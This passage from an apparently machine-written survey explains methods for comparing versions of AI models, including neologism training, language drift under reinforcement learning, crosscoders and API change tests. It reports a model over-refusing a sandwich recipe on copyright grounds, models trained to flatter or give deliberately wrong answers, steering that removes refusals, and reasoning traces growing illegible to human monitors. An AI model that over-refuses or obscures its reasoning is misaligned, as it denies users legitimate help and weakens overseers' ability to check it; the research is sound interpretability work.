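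### A trial on words with known meanings

Researchers can check how far to trust such tests by trying them on words whose meaning they already know. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained such words into Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. For each word, they added one new embedding and trained only that embedding, using 2,100 examples in which a user asked a question and requested the kind of answer the word named. In one set of examples, every answer was one sentence long. In others, the model flattered the user, refused to answer, or gave deliberately wrong answers.

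Hewitt and colleagues trained a model on examples that used new words without defining them, then asked it what each word meant. The model described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such definitions, they put each one in the prompt in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each prompt closed.

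Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap. Longer definitions, which a stronger model had summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%. Even the best one-word synonym for each concept closed only 39% on average. A model's own explanation of a word can therefore be quite accurate, but an evaluator should ask for more than a synonym.

Some synonyms changed a model's behaviour but made no sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An evaluator who published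 "lack" as the gloss would mislead human readers, even though the word passes the substitution test.

A definition can also pass because the test measures too little. The long definition of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. But it included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short, and make spelling mistakes. A judge scoring only wrongness would give such replies high marks, even though an ordinary wrong answer is a fluent sentence with a false claim. An evaluator should compare several aspects of the behaviour after a substitution, such as length, fluency and content.

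The model's synonyms for a trained word also seem to reflect the embedding that the word started from. Hewitt and colleagues started the word for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as synonyms. They started the word that made the model use "like" more often from "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. A word whose meaning changes between versions also starts from an old meaning, so a new version might give the word's old definition while using it differently.

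### Measuring change over many uses

Testing glosses one at a time is too slow for a whole vocabulary. Linguists have measures that can automatically rank thousands of words by how much their use has changed, so people need to read only the most likely cases. They developed these measures for human writing from different periods, but an evaluator could apply them to text from two versions of a model.

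Card (2023), in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, hides each use of a word and has a language model guess what belongs in the gap. He keeps the five likeliest guesses for each use and adds them up, which gives a distribution of replacements for each period. To compare two distributions P and Q, he uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

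M is the average of P and Q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums P(v) × log(P(v) / M(v)) over all replacements v. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no replacements.

Suppose the replacements for "watchers" are half "viewers" and half "fans" in the old version, and half "viewers" and half "overseers" in the new one. In M, "viewers" has a share of one half, and "fans" and "overseers" have a quarter each. Each KL term is then ½ × log₂(1) + ½ × log₂(2) = 0.5, so the JSD is also 0.5.

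A raw score like this is hard to interpret because it depends strongly on how common the word is. This is probably because a distribution based on only a few uses is noisy. Card corrects for this by comparing each word with others whose frequency is between half and twice its own. If "watchers" has a raw score of 0.5 and 93% of its comparison words score no higher, its corrected score is 0.93.

On English text from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, "plane" scored 0.97, and its most common replacements changed from words such as "line" and "surface" to "aircraft" and "jet". "Graft" also scored 0.97, and its replacements changed from "tree" and "plant" to "corruption" and "bribery". An evaluator can read these lists and use them to draft a short definition.

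Across five sets of words that people had rated for change, Card's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, compared with 0.48 for an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding per period. The older method did much better in Swedish, with a correlation of 0.63 to Card's 0.31. Card's method also ranked some individual words badly. It placed "ounce" last of 37 English words for change, while human raters placed it 11th. The scores are good enough for deciding which words to read first, but not as evidence about any single word.

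*UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) uses embeddings of the word itself instead of replacements for it. One of its measures is the average distance between a use from one period and a use from the other. Another groups all the uses into clusters, then uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how each period's uses are distributed across them.

All these measures need many examples from both sides of the comparison, and a word that a new version has just begun to overuse may be rare in the old version's output. If the old version used "watchers" only twice, there would be only ten replacements to count. In that case, human text is a better baseline. A high score doesn't show that the word has acquired a new meaning, because the replacements for a word surrounded by gibberish will look unusual too.

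### When "wait" stops being a warning

Kou and colleagues used similar measures to track the word "wait" across successive checkpoints of AI models. Many people treat the word as a sign that a model is about to correct itself, and some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty count it as an expression of doubt.

Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rarely introduced the word "wait". They examined 18 models that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning and whose starting models hardly ever wrote it. The models' accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. Of 14 models that had learned from examples of other models' reasoning, 13 did use it. A rise in "wait" may therefore reflect a change in the training data rather than better reasoning.

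Reinforcement learning sometimes made "wait" much more frequent in models that already used it. In one series of checkpoints from OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish every stage of training, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0. Before this training, the model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" and then checked a step. Afterwards, one solution contained the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

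To find out what the word signalled, Kou and colleagues gave each checkpoint the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, then recorded whether "wait" or a similar word such as "hmm" followed within two sentences. They summarised the results with two numbers from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

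The hit rate is the share of errors that the word follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it follows. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the word separates errors from correct steps better, and a lower c means the model writes it more readily.

In an invented example, an old version writes "wait" after 50% of errors and 16% of correct steps, and a new version writes it after 84% of errors and 31% of correct steps. Then d′ rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and c falls from 0.5 to −0.25. The word has become a better signal of errors, but the false alarm rate has nearly doubled. OLMo-3 changed in this direction during reinforcement learning. A count of "wait" therefore measures different things in the two versions, even though the word's dictionary meaning hasn't changed.

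Kou and colleagues also had AI judges label which passages contained real revisions. They found that the AI labels could show the opposite trend from human labels, so a model's judgement of a gloss needs human checks too.

### How far training can move a model's language

These studies describe particular words, while Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask which kinds of training let a model's language as a whole drift from human usage. They compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example traces and answers. In RLVR, it writes its own traces and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the trace.

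They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E [ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, z a trace, y an answer, and P the probability that a person would write that trace and answer. E is the average over human prompts. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and large if the model gives very low probability to text that people would write. Nobody can calculate P, so the definition is only a theoretical tool.

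To prove their three theorems, Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any series of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls, and an SFT run as any series in which the model never gets worse at predicting the examples. They assume that the vocabulary and all lengths are finite, that people, models and the SFT data give every possible trace and answer a nonzero probability, and that no prompt in the RLVR data has all its answers equally likely.

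- RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. Imagine a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, and drift grows without limit.
- SFT does have a finite limit, which depends on the starting model and the examples. A model that predicts the examples well can't give extremely low probability to text like them.
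- Any cap on drift also caps the reward. A model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best model under the cap raises the reward, and the result must exceed the cap.

The theorem about RLVR concerns possible runs rather than likely ones. Sullivan and Koller accept that RLVR need not cause drift, and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The limit for SFT is finite but may be very large, because it depends on the largest ratio between human and example probabilities across all possible traces.

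The theorem about reward doesn't establish that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Suppose people answer a type of question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same traces that people write when they reach each answer. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.37. At 99.9999% it is 1.06, and at 100% it is infinite, although every trace is still in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift can come from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that keeps humanlike traces but gives correct answers must be using the words with a different meaning. But the model could instead write a correct argument, in plain English, that few people would have thought of. Its drift would be high by their definition, even though anyone could read the argument.

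### Partial traces and separate runs

Sullivan and Koller tested the contrast between the two kinds of training on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and trained each model five times with each method, for 30 runs in all. Since they couldn't calculate drift, they measured how well other models could follow the traces.

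Three small chat models read fragments of each trace, cut at ten points from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, without seeing the original question. They had to guess the answer the trace was heading for, whether or not it was correct. A trace counted as easy to follow if they could guess that answer early. In the table, the legibility figures are areas between the RLVR and SFT curves, and a negative figure means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

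| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, accuracy matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to the method's other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Legibility to the method's other runs, accuracy matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

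Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between Qwen and the others to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen often gave a correct answer and then kept writing more questions, so about two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could hardly solve the problems and had to learn new behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three small models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in many other ways.

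The last two rows compare runs that started from the same model and used the same method. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs were worse at following one another's traces than SFT runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, which would mean that a gloss for one version might fail for another version trained the same way. A simpler possible explanation is that the RLVR traces were muddled and would have been hard for any reader to follow. Testing whether each run follows its own fragments better than the other runs do would help distinguish these explanations.

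The traces are readable but odd. In one problem, Lily has 50 friends, Amy has 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they have together. A Gemma model trained with RLVR wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", then added 20 to get the correct answer, 120. Either the model made a false statement about Lily, or it used "Lily's total friends" to mean Lily's number counted twice, once for each girl. Davidson's interpreter faces the same choice between a false belief and an unusual meaning, and an evaluator would need more traces with the same phrase to decide.

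### Illegible traces that still do work

Larger models have produced more extreme text. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense inside otherwise sound traces. Removing the nonsense made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests it helped them.

Removing the words can't by itself show that they carried meaning, because a model also does some computation while it writes each token, whatever the token is. Sullivan and Koller checked for this in their own small models by replacing each trace with one of similar length from a different problem. The probability of the original answer fell in every run, by about 0.9 in some of the Qwen runs but by only 0.05 in one Gemma run trained with SFT. For most of these models, then, the length of the trace alone wasn't enough to support the original answer. A test like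 Jose's would benefit from the same swap.

Researchers also disagree about how common illegible traces are. Some who have read many traces from other developers' models say they have seen nothing as strange as o3's, and one could not reproduce the kind of text Jose reported. Others reply that developers may have trained those models to write readable traces. There is some evidence that such training can reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller report that the makers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, found that a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but the model less accurate. Bilingual people also mix languages, however, so the model's mixing may not be drift.

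The dispute is hard to resolve while developers don't disclose how they train on traces. No trace could count against the claim that drift is the normal result of reinforcement learning if unreadable traces are taken as evidence for it and readable ones only as evidence of hidden countermeasures. Undisclosed training also affects comparisons between versions, so when a new version's traces become plainer, an evaluator should ask the developer whether it rewarded plain traces. Such training could change how the reasoning looks without making it a better guide to what the model will do.

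## Comparing the internal representations of two versions

An evaluator who has the weights of both versions can compare their activations as well as the reasoning they write. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, and they are part of the evidence Chalmers wanted interpreters to use. But the two versions' activations may not correspond. One version may represent each token with 4,096 numbers and the next with 2,880. Even if both use 4,096, the tenth number in one version may be unrelated to the tenth in the other.

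Philosophers have also debated how to compare concepts across networks. In 1989 Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a network's activation space, which has one axis for each unit and in which similar concepts lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two concepts can share a position only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes mean the same. To compare two networks' concepts, we would first have to compare what their axes mean, which is the same problem.

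### Distances between the same inputs

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed a way round this objection, and they developed the method further in 2000. They agreed that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, but argued that we can compare those relations without interpreting the axes. Both networks receive the same inputs, so each point in one space corresponds to a known point in the other. The evaluator measures the distance between every pair of points within each network, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of distances.

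In this invented example, two versions read the same four comments. The old version's distances are:

| | Threat | Insult | Joke | Compliment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Insult | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Joke | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Compliment | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The new version's distances are:

| | Threat | Insult | Joke | Compliment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
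| Insult | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Joke | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Compliment | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Each table gives the distances for six pairs of comments, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.65. If the evaluator leaves out the insult, the remaining distances in the new version are exactly twice those in the old one, so the correlation is 1. Only the insult has therefore moved relative to the other comments, from beside the threat to beside the joke. The evaluator now knows to investigate the insult, but still doesn't know whether the new version has a different concept of harm or a different opinion of insults.

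Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. Some networks received the light readings as decimals and others as binary digits. The distances between samples in the two input formats had a correlation of about 0.6, but after training, the correlation between the networks' internal distances was above 0.8. All the networks were trained on the same five categories, however, so the correlation might be much lower for two versions of a language model trained on different harm policies.

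*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes a related method that neuroscientists use to compare brains with computer models. Neuroscientists too have trouble matching a model's units with the channels of a brain recording.

### Alignment scores and stitching

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, compares similarities instead of distances. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts each unit's average activation and then calculates

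CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the old version's activations on inputs i and j, Lᵢⱼ is the same for the new version, and each sum covers all pairs of inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.87 for the four comments. The correlation of distances for the same comments was 0.65, so neither number is a percentage of shared meaning.

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers run text through the early layers of one model, convert the activations with a small trained layer, and feed the result into the later layers of another. If the combined model works well, the first model's activations contain the information that the second model's later layers use.

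These methods differ in which changes they detect. If the new version's activations are a shifted, rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the old ones, the correlation of distances and CKA are both 1, and stitching works perfectly. If the new version also stretches one direction tenfold, such as the one that separates insults from jokes, the correlation and CKA usually fall, but stitching still works because the conversion layer can learn to undo the stretch. An evaluator may therefore prefer stitching for checking whether the information is still there, but not for measuring how prominent it is.

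A few extreme activations can dominate both scores. Suppose the old version places the threat, insult, joke and compliment at 0, 1, 4 and 6 along a line, as in the first table, and another version places them at 1, 6, 0 and 4. CKA is 0.00 and the correlation of distances is −0.60. Adding a fifth input that both versions place at 60 raises CKA to 0.98 and the correlation to 0.99, even though the original four comments have not moved.

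Real language models have such outliers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found activations in Qwen3-8B up to ten times the median size, especially at the first token of a text. They excluded any activation more than twice the median for its batch from their own comparison. An evaluator should check whether a similarity score stays about the same when outliers are excluded in this way.

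Agreement can also come from a poor choice of inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism may explain some contradictory findings from distance-based comparisons of primate vision and neural networks. For example, if every wolf in the test set stands in snow and every dog stands on grass, a network that detects backgrounds, like the image classifier that applied "wolf" to snow, can produce distances similar to those from a network that detects animals.

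Stitching can also miss a concept that both models have. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to those of Qwen3-8B, and used it to transfer a Llama feature for floating islands. They then steered both models by adding the feature's vector to the activations during text generation. Llama described a floating island resort, but Qwen repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". An AI judge gave the two outputs the lowest similarity score. Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so the map may have failed to find the right direction.

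### One dictionary for two models

A similarity score does not show which concepts have changed. To identify them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to insults and another to legal language. But if researchers train a separate dictionary for each version, they cannot compare the features directly, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out.

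Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that learns one dictionary for both models. A crosscoder works as follows:

1. Researchers run the same text through both versions and record the activations, usually from a middle layer. Call them a for the old version and b for the new one.
2. An encoder reads both and produces one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero.
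3. Each version has its own decoder, which gives every feature a vector. The old version's decoder rebuilds a as â = Σ fᵢuᵢ plus a constant, and the new version's rebuilds b as b̂ = Σ fᵢvᵢ plus another constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

The first two terms penalise errors in reconstructing the activations. The third penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of features for every token, and few of them would be easy to interpret.

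Because both decoders use the same strengths, a feature is active on the same texts in both versions, although its vectors may point in different directions. This is close to Laakso and Cottrell's idea, since shared inputs again do the work that shared axes would have done. The lengths of the two vectors show how much each version uses the feature:

R = ‖vᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both versions share the feature, a value near 1 means only the new version has it, and a value near 0 means only the old version has it.

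Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. This suggests that fine-tuning left most of the representations in place, though the researchers called the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive features tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things.

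Crosscoders can also track features across successive snapshots of a model during training, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe an alternative for fine-tuning in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They train a dictionary on the original model, then fine-tune the dictionary too, to see how each feature changes.

### Features wrongly marked as new

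The three clear groups were partly an artefact of the training method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the penalty term can make a feature look exclusive to a fine-tuned model when the base model also has it.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty reduces one of a feature's vectors to zero. As an invented example, suppose a feature has a strength of 1, λ is 2, and the ideal vectors have lengths of 0.9 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. If the crosscoder gives the base vector a length of d, the loss is (0.9 − d)² + 2d, which is lowest when d is 0. The same calculation gives the chat vector a length of 2. The feature therefore looks new in the chat model, although the base model also had it, with a vector 30% as long.

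In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features in the two models. One shared feature with two vectors of length 3 adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with one vector of length 3, also add 6, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

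To detect these mistakes, they took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model, calculated the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the part that it did reconstruct reveals decoupling.

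They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features per token. A base vector can then keep its proper length without being penalised, and describing one concept with two features uses up a place that another feature could have taken.

Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original kind marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the checks. With BatchTopK, most of the features marked as exclusive passed. These included one for requests for harmful instructions and another for prejudiced remarks. The second feature did not respond to a question about building a bomb. An evaluator could use such features to see whether a change in refusals affects one kind of request or all of them.

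To test whether the exclusive features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. Over the first nine tokens measured, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by the lengths of their vectors did not identify the important ones.

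Even with the corrected method, the activity that the crosscoders failed to rebuild contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour over full replies as the activity they did rebuild. The method also does not show whether a "new" feature is a concept that the chat model learned during fine-tuning or an old one that now responds to different texts.

### Comparing different architectures

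Developers sometimes change a model's architecture and tokenizer between releases. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models that differ in both ways. To handle different tokenizers, they matched stretches of text. If one tokenizer kept "1989" as one token and the other split it into "198" and "9", they compared the activations at the end of the number. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts with Llama and Qwen.

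They also changed the crosscoder's design. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because these help reconstruct both models' activations. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves 5% of the dictionary for each model and shares the other 90%. Each model's encoder and decoder are disconnected from the features reserved for the other model, so those features are exclusive by design.

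To check the shared features, the researchers took a direction associated with flattery in Llama and used the ten closest shared features to translate it into a direction for Qwen. Steering each model along its own direction made both flatter the user in similar ways. An evaluator could use this method to test whether two versions of a model represent flattery in the same way internally.

Qwen's exclusive features included one for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. The researchers steered both models with each feature on 30 prompts, and an AI judge rated the replies. Each feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other. When the researchers weakened the Communist Party feature, Qwen answered more truthfully about Tiananmen Square, which it otherwise refused to discuss.

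They had expected to find political features, but not the feature they found in a second comparison, which controls refusals about copyright in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Weakening it stopped these refusals, and strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The method is attractive mainly because it can find differences that nobody thought to test for, whereas a set of test questions covers only what its designers had in mind.

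The results of controlled tests were more mixed. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of these 102 concepts than the ordinary one, but it generally produced more false positives too. Some were shared concepts placed in a part of the dictionary reserved for one model, and others matched no concept.

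The researchers defend this trade-off because auditors can discard false alarms later but cannot recover a difference the method missed. But for a claim that a new version has acquired a concept, a false positive is the worse mistake. The design also reserves about 6,500 features for each model however much the models differ, so the number of exclusive features does not measure how much has changed. With two very similar versions, many reserved features would probably be duplicates. The method did not work well in preliminary comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, a pair that resembles most successive releases more than Llama and Qwen do.

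Results also vary between training runs. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower Chinese features in two or three. An evaluator should train several crosscoders and report how many of them show each difference.

### When one hidden variable determines another

A crosscoder looks for correspondences in data, but cannot guarantee that one exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when it must. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature of a gas. Applied to two versions of a model, the theorem concerns two observations, X₁ and X₂, and has three conditions:

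- *Agreement:* both versions assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation:* once we know either version's latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to determine the old version's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

If all three conditions hold, the new version's latent determines the old version's latent, whatever else the new one contains. Any information X₁ and X₂ share must be in the new latent, because otherwise they would still be informative about each other once we knew that latent. The old latent is shared information because we can work it out from either observation.

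Wentworth and Lorell also prove that redundancy is necessary for such a guarantee. Once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂, so the new version could use X₁ as its latent. It could also use X₂, for the same reason. The old latent follows from the new one in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If we know the bias, we learn nothing more about one batch from the other. We can almost always infer from either batch which side came up more often in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

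A website's standard for removing insults might come close to meeting the conditions. If moderators have made 2,000 decisions, we can use either half to estimate roughly how severe an insult has to be before they remove it. Once we know that standard, seeing one half helps us little in predicting the other. Two versions that predict these decisions equally well should therefore both contain the standard in some form. The judgement that a single comment is harmful is less likely to qualify, because it may depend on the whole comment, in which case we couldn't infer it from either half.

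An evaluator can check some of these conditions. They can test agreement by comparing the probabilities that both versions give to the same observations, though versions that disagree about the cases of interest will fail. To test redundancy, they can train a small predictor to recover the latent from each observation separately. If the predictor succeeds on fresh data, redundancy holds approximately, but failure is inconclusive because a better predictor might still succeed.

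Mediation is harder to confirm. It fails if X₁ improves predictions of X₂ even when the predictor knows the latent, but if X₁ brings no improvement, the predictor may have missed a connection. The evaluator also needs to find each version's latent among its activations, and a single crosscoder feature will rarely account for everything that two pieces of text have in common. Wentworth and Lorell ran no experiments on language models. Their theorem is more useful for choosing which concepts to compare than for confirming that a feature has kept its meaning.

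### Different uses of the same feature

Two versions can have perfectly matched features and still use them differently. Both might represent insults the same way, but the old version might respond with a warning and the new one with a joke. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that almost all shared features had closely aligned vectors, which they took as a sign that the features had the same function. A few thousand had vectors with little or no alignment, and they suspected that the fine-tuned model was using those concepts in a new way. But aligned vectors don't rule out a new use, because the later layers that read them may have changed.

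An evaluator can test whether two versions use a feature in the same way by steering each version with its own vector for that feature and comparing the replies. If strengthening the insult feature makes the old version more likely to call a comment harmful but doesn't have this effect on the new one, the new version treats insults differently even though both represent them similarly.

All these methods require activations from both versions, and companies that sell access to their models rarely provide them. Computation is a smaller obstacle, at least for models of modest size. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three graphics processors to collect activations and another day on one processor to train each crosscoder. They also sent about 500,000 queries to another AI model to help interpret the features.

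A developer could give outsiders some of this evidence without releasing the weights. For example, an evaluator could supply a few hundred comments and ask for the distances between the activations they produce in each version. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to calculate the distances honestly.

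## Finding a break in a series and deciding how to report it

A series of scores can break because the model's replies have changed or because the test no longer measures the same thing, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a test asks who holds the men's 100-metre record, and a sprinter then breaks that record. A model that keeps naming the old champion starts to lose marks, although its replies haven't changed. If a model becomes more willing to help, its replies change, but its refusal rate still measures the same thing.

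Statistical tests can show that replies have changed, and sometimes when. Checking whether the measurement has kept its meaning requires other evidence, such as replies labelled under both definitions or a set of anchor items.

### Testing whether replies have changed

A two-sample test calculates how unlikely the difference between two samples would be if they came from identical sources. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies such a test to models served through a company's API, the interface through which programs send requests. The user compares the API's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model.

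The test needs a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two replies are. One simple kernel is the share of positions at which both replies have the same character. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z)

Here y and y′ are two replies from the old source, z and z′ are two replies from the new one, and E is an average over replies to the same prompt and then over prompts. If the sources are identical, two replies from different sources are as similar on average as two from the same source, so the MMD is zero.

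In an invented example, the old version answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and the new version answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. The two words share no letter at any position, so k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The average of k is 0.82 for pairs of answers within the old version, 0.58 within the new version and 0.66 across the two, so the MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

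To check whether 0.08 could be due to chance, the evaluator can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. With ten replies per version, divided 9 to 1 and 7 to 3, more than half of the random splits give a value at least as large. With 100 replies per version in the same proportions, fewer than one in a thousand do. The test's *power*, the chance that it detects a real change of a given size, therefore depends heavily on the number of replies.

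Whether the test finds a difference also depends on the kernel. A kernel that counts only identical replies as matches can detect any difference given enough samples, but long replies are so rarely identical that it seldom detects one in a small sample. Gao and colleagues argue that kernels that count partial matches are more useful in that case, even though they cannot detect every possible difference. If a kernel compares replies position by position and a new version starts each reply with "Sure!", all the later characters shift and few of them match, even if the content is the same.

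Later tests need fewer requests or detect smaller changes:

- Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one reply per prompt from the API and compare it with replies from the evaluator's own copy of the model, typically 100 of them, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. They score each reply by how highly the copy ranks its tokens. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. For the same number of API requests, this test beat the MMD in every setting they tried, but the evaluator needs a copy of the model.
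- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and track the average log probabilities that the API returns with it. They could detect one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to keep the cost down for users who have no special access to the model.
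- *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap test for relays, services that pass a user's requests on to a model.

These tests are useful for checking that a version has *not* changed between two runs. TAIRC points out that Google moves its "latest" model names to each new release, while OpenAI and Anthropic also offer names tied to a fixed release. An evaluator who reruns an old version can test whether its replies still match the ones saved months earlier. The tests are of little use for comparing two announced releases, because everyone already knows that the model has changed. A test that detects one step of fine-tuning would flag almost any new release, including one with exactly the same refusal rate.

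### Finding the date of a change

An evaluator who runs the same test every day can use change-point detection, which estimates whether and when a series shifted. A simple method, first developed for factory quality control, adds up small excesses until they are too large to be chance. Suppose a model normally refuses 10% of 400 freshly drawn prompts a day, and the evaluator wants to catch a rise to 13%. The halfway point is 11.5%, so the running total after day t is

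Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 11.5)

where xₜ is that day's refusal rate in per cent. The evaluator raises an alarm when the total exceeds 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
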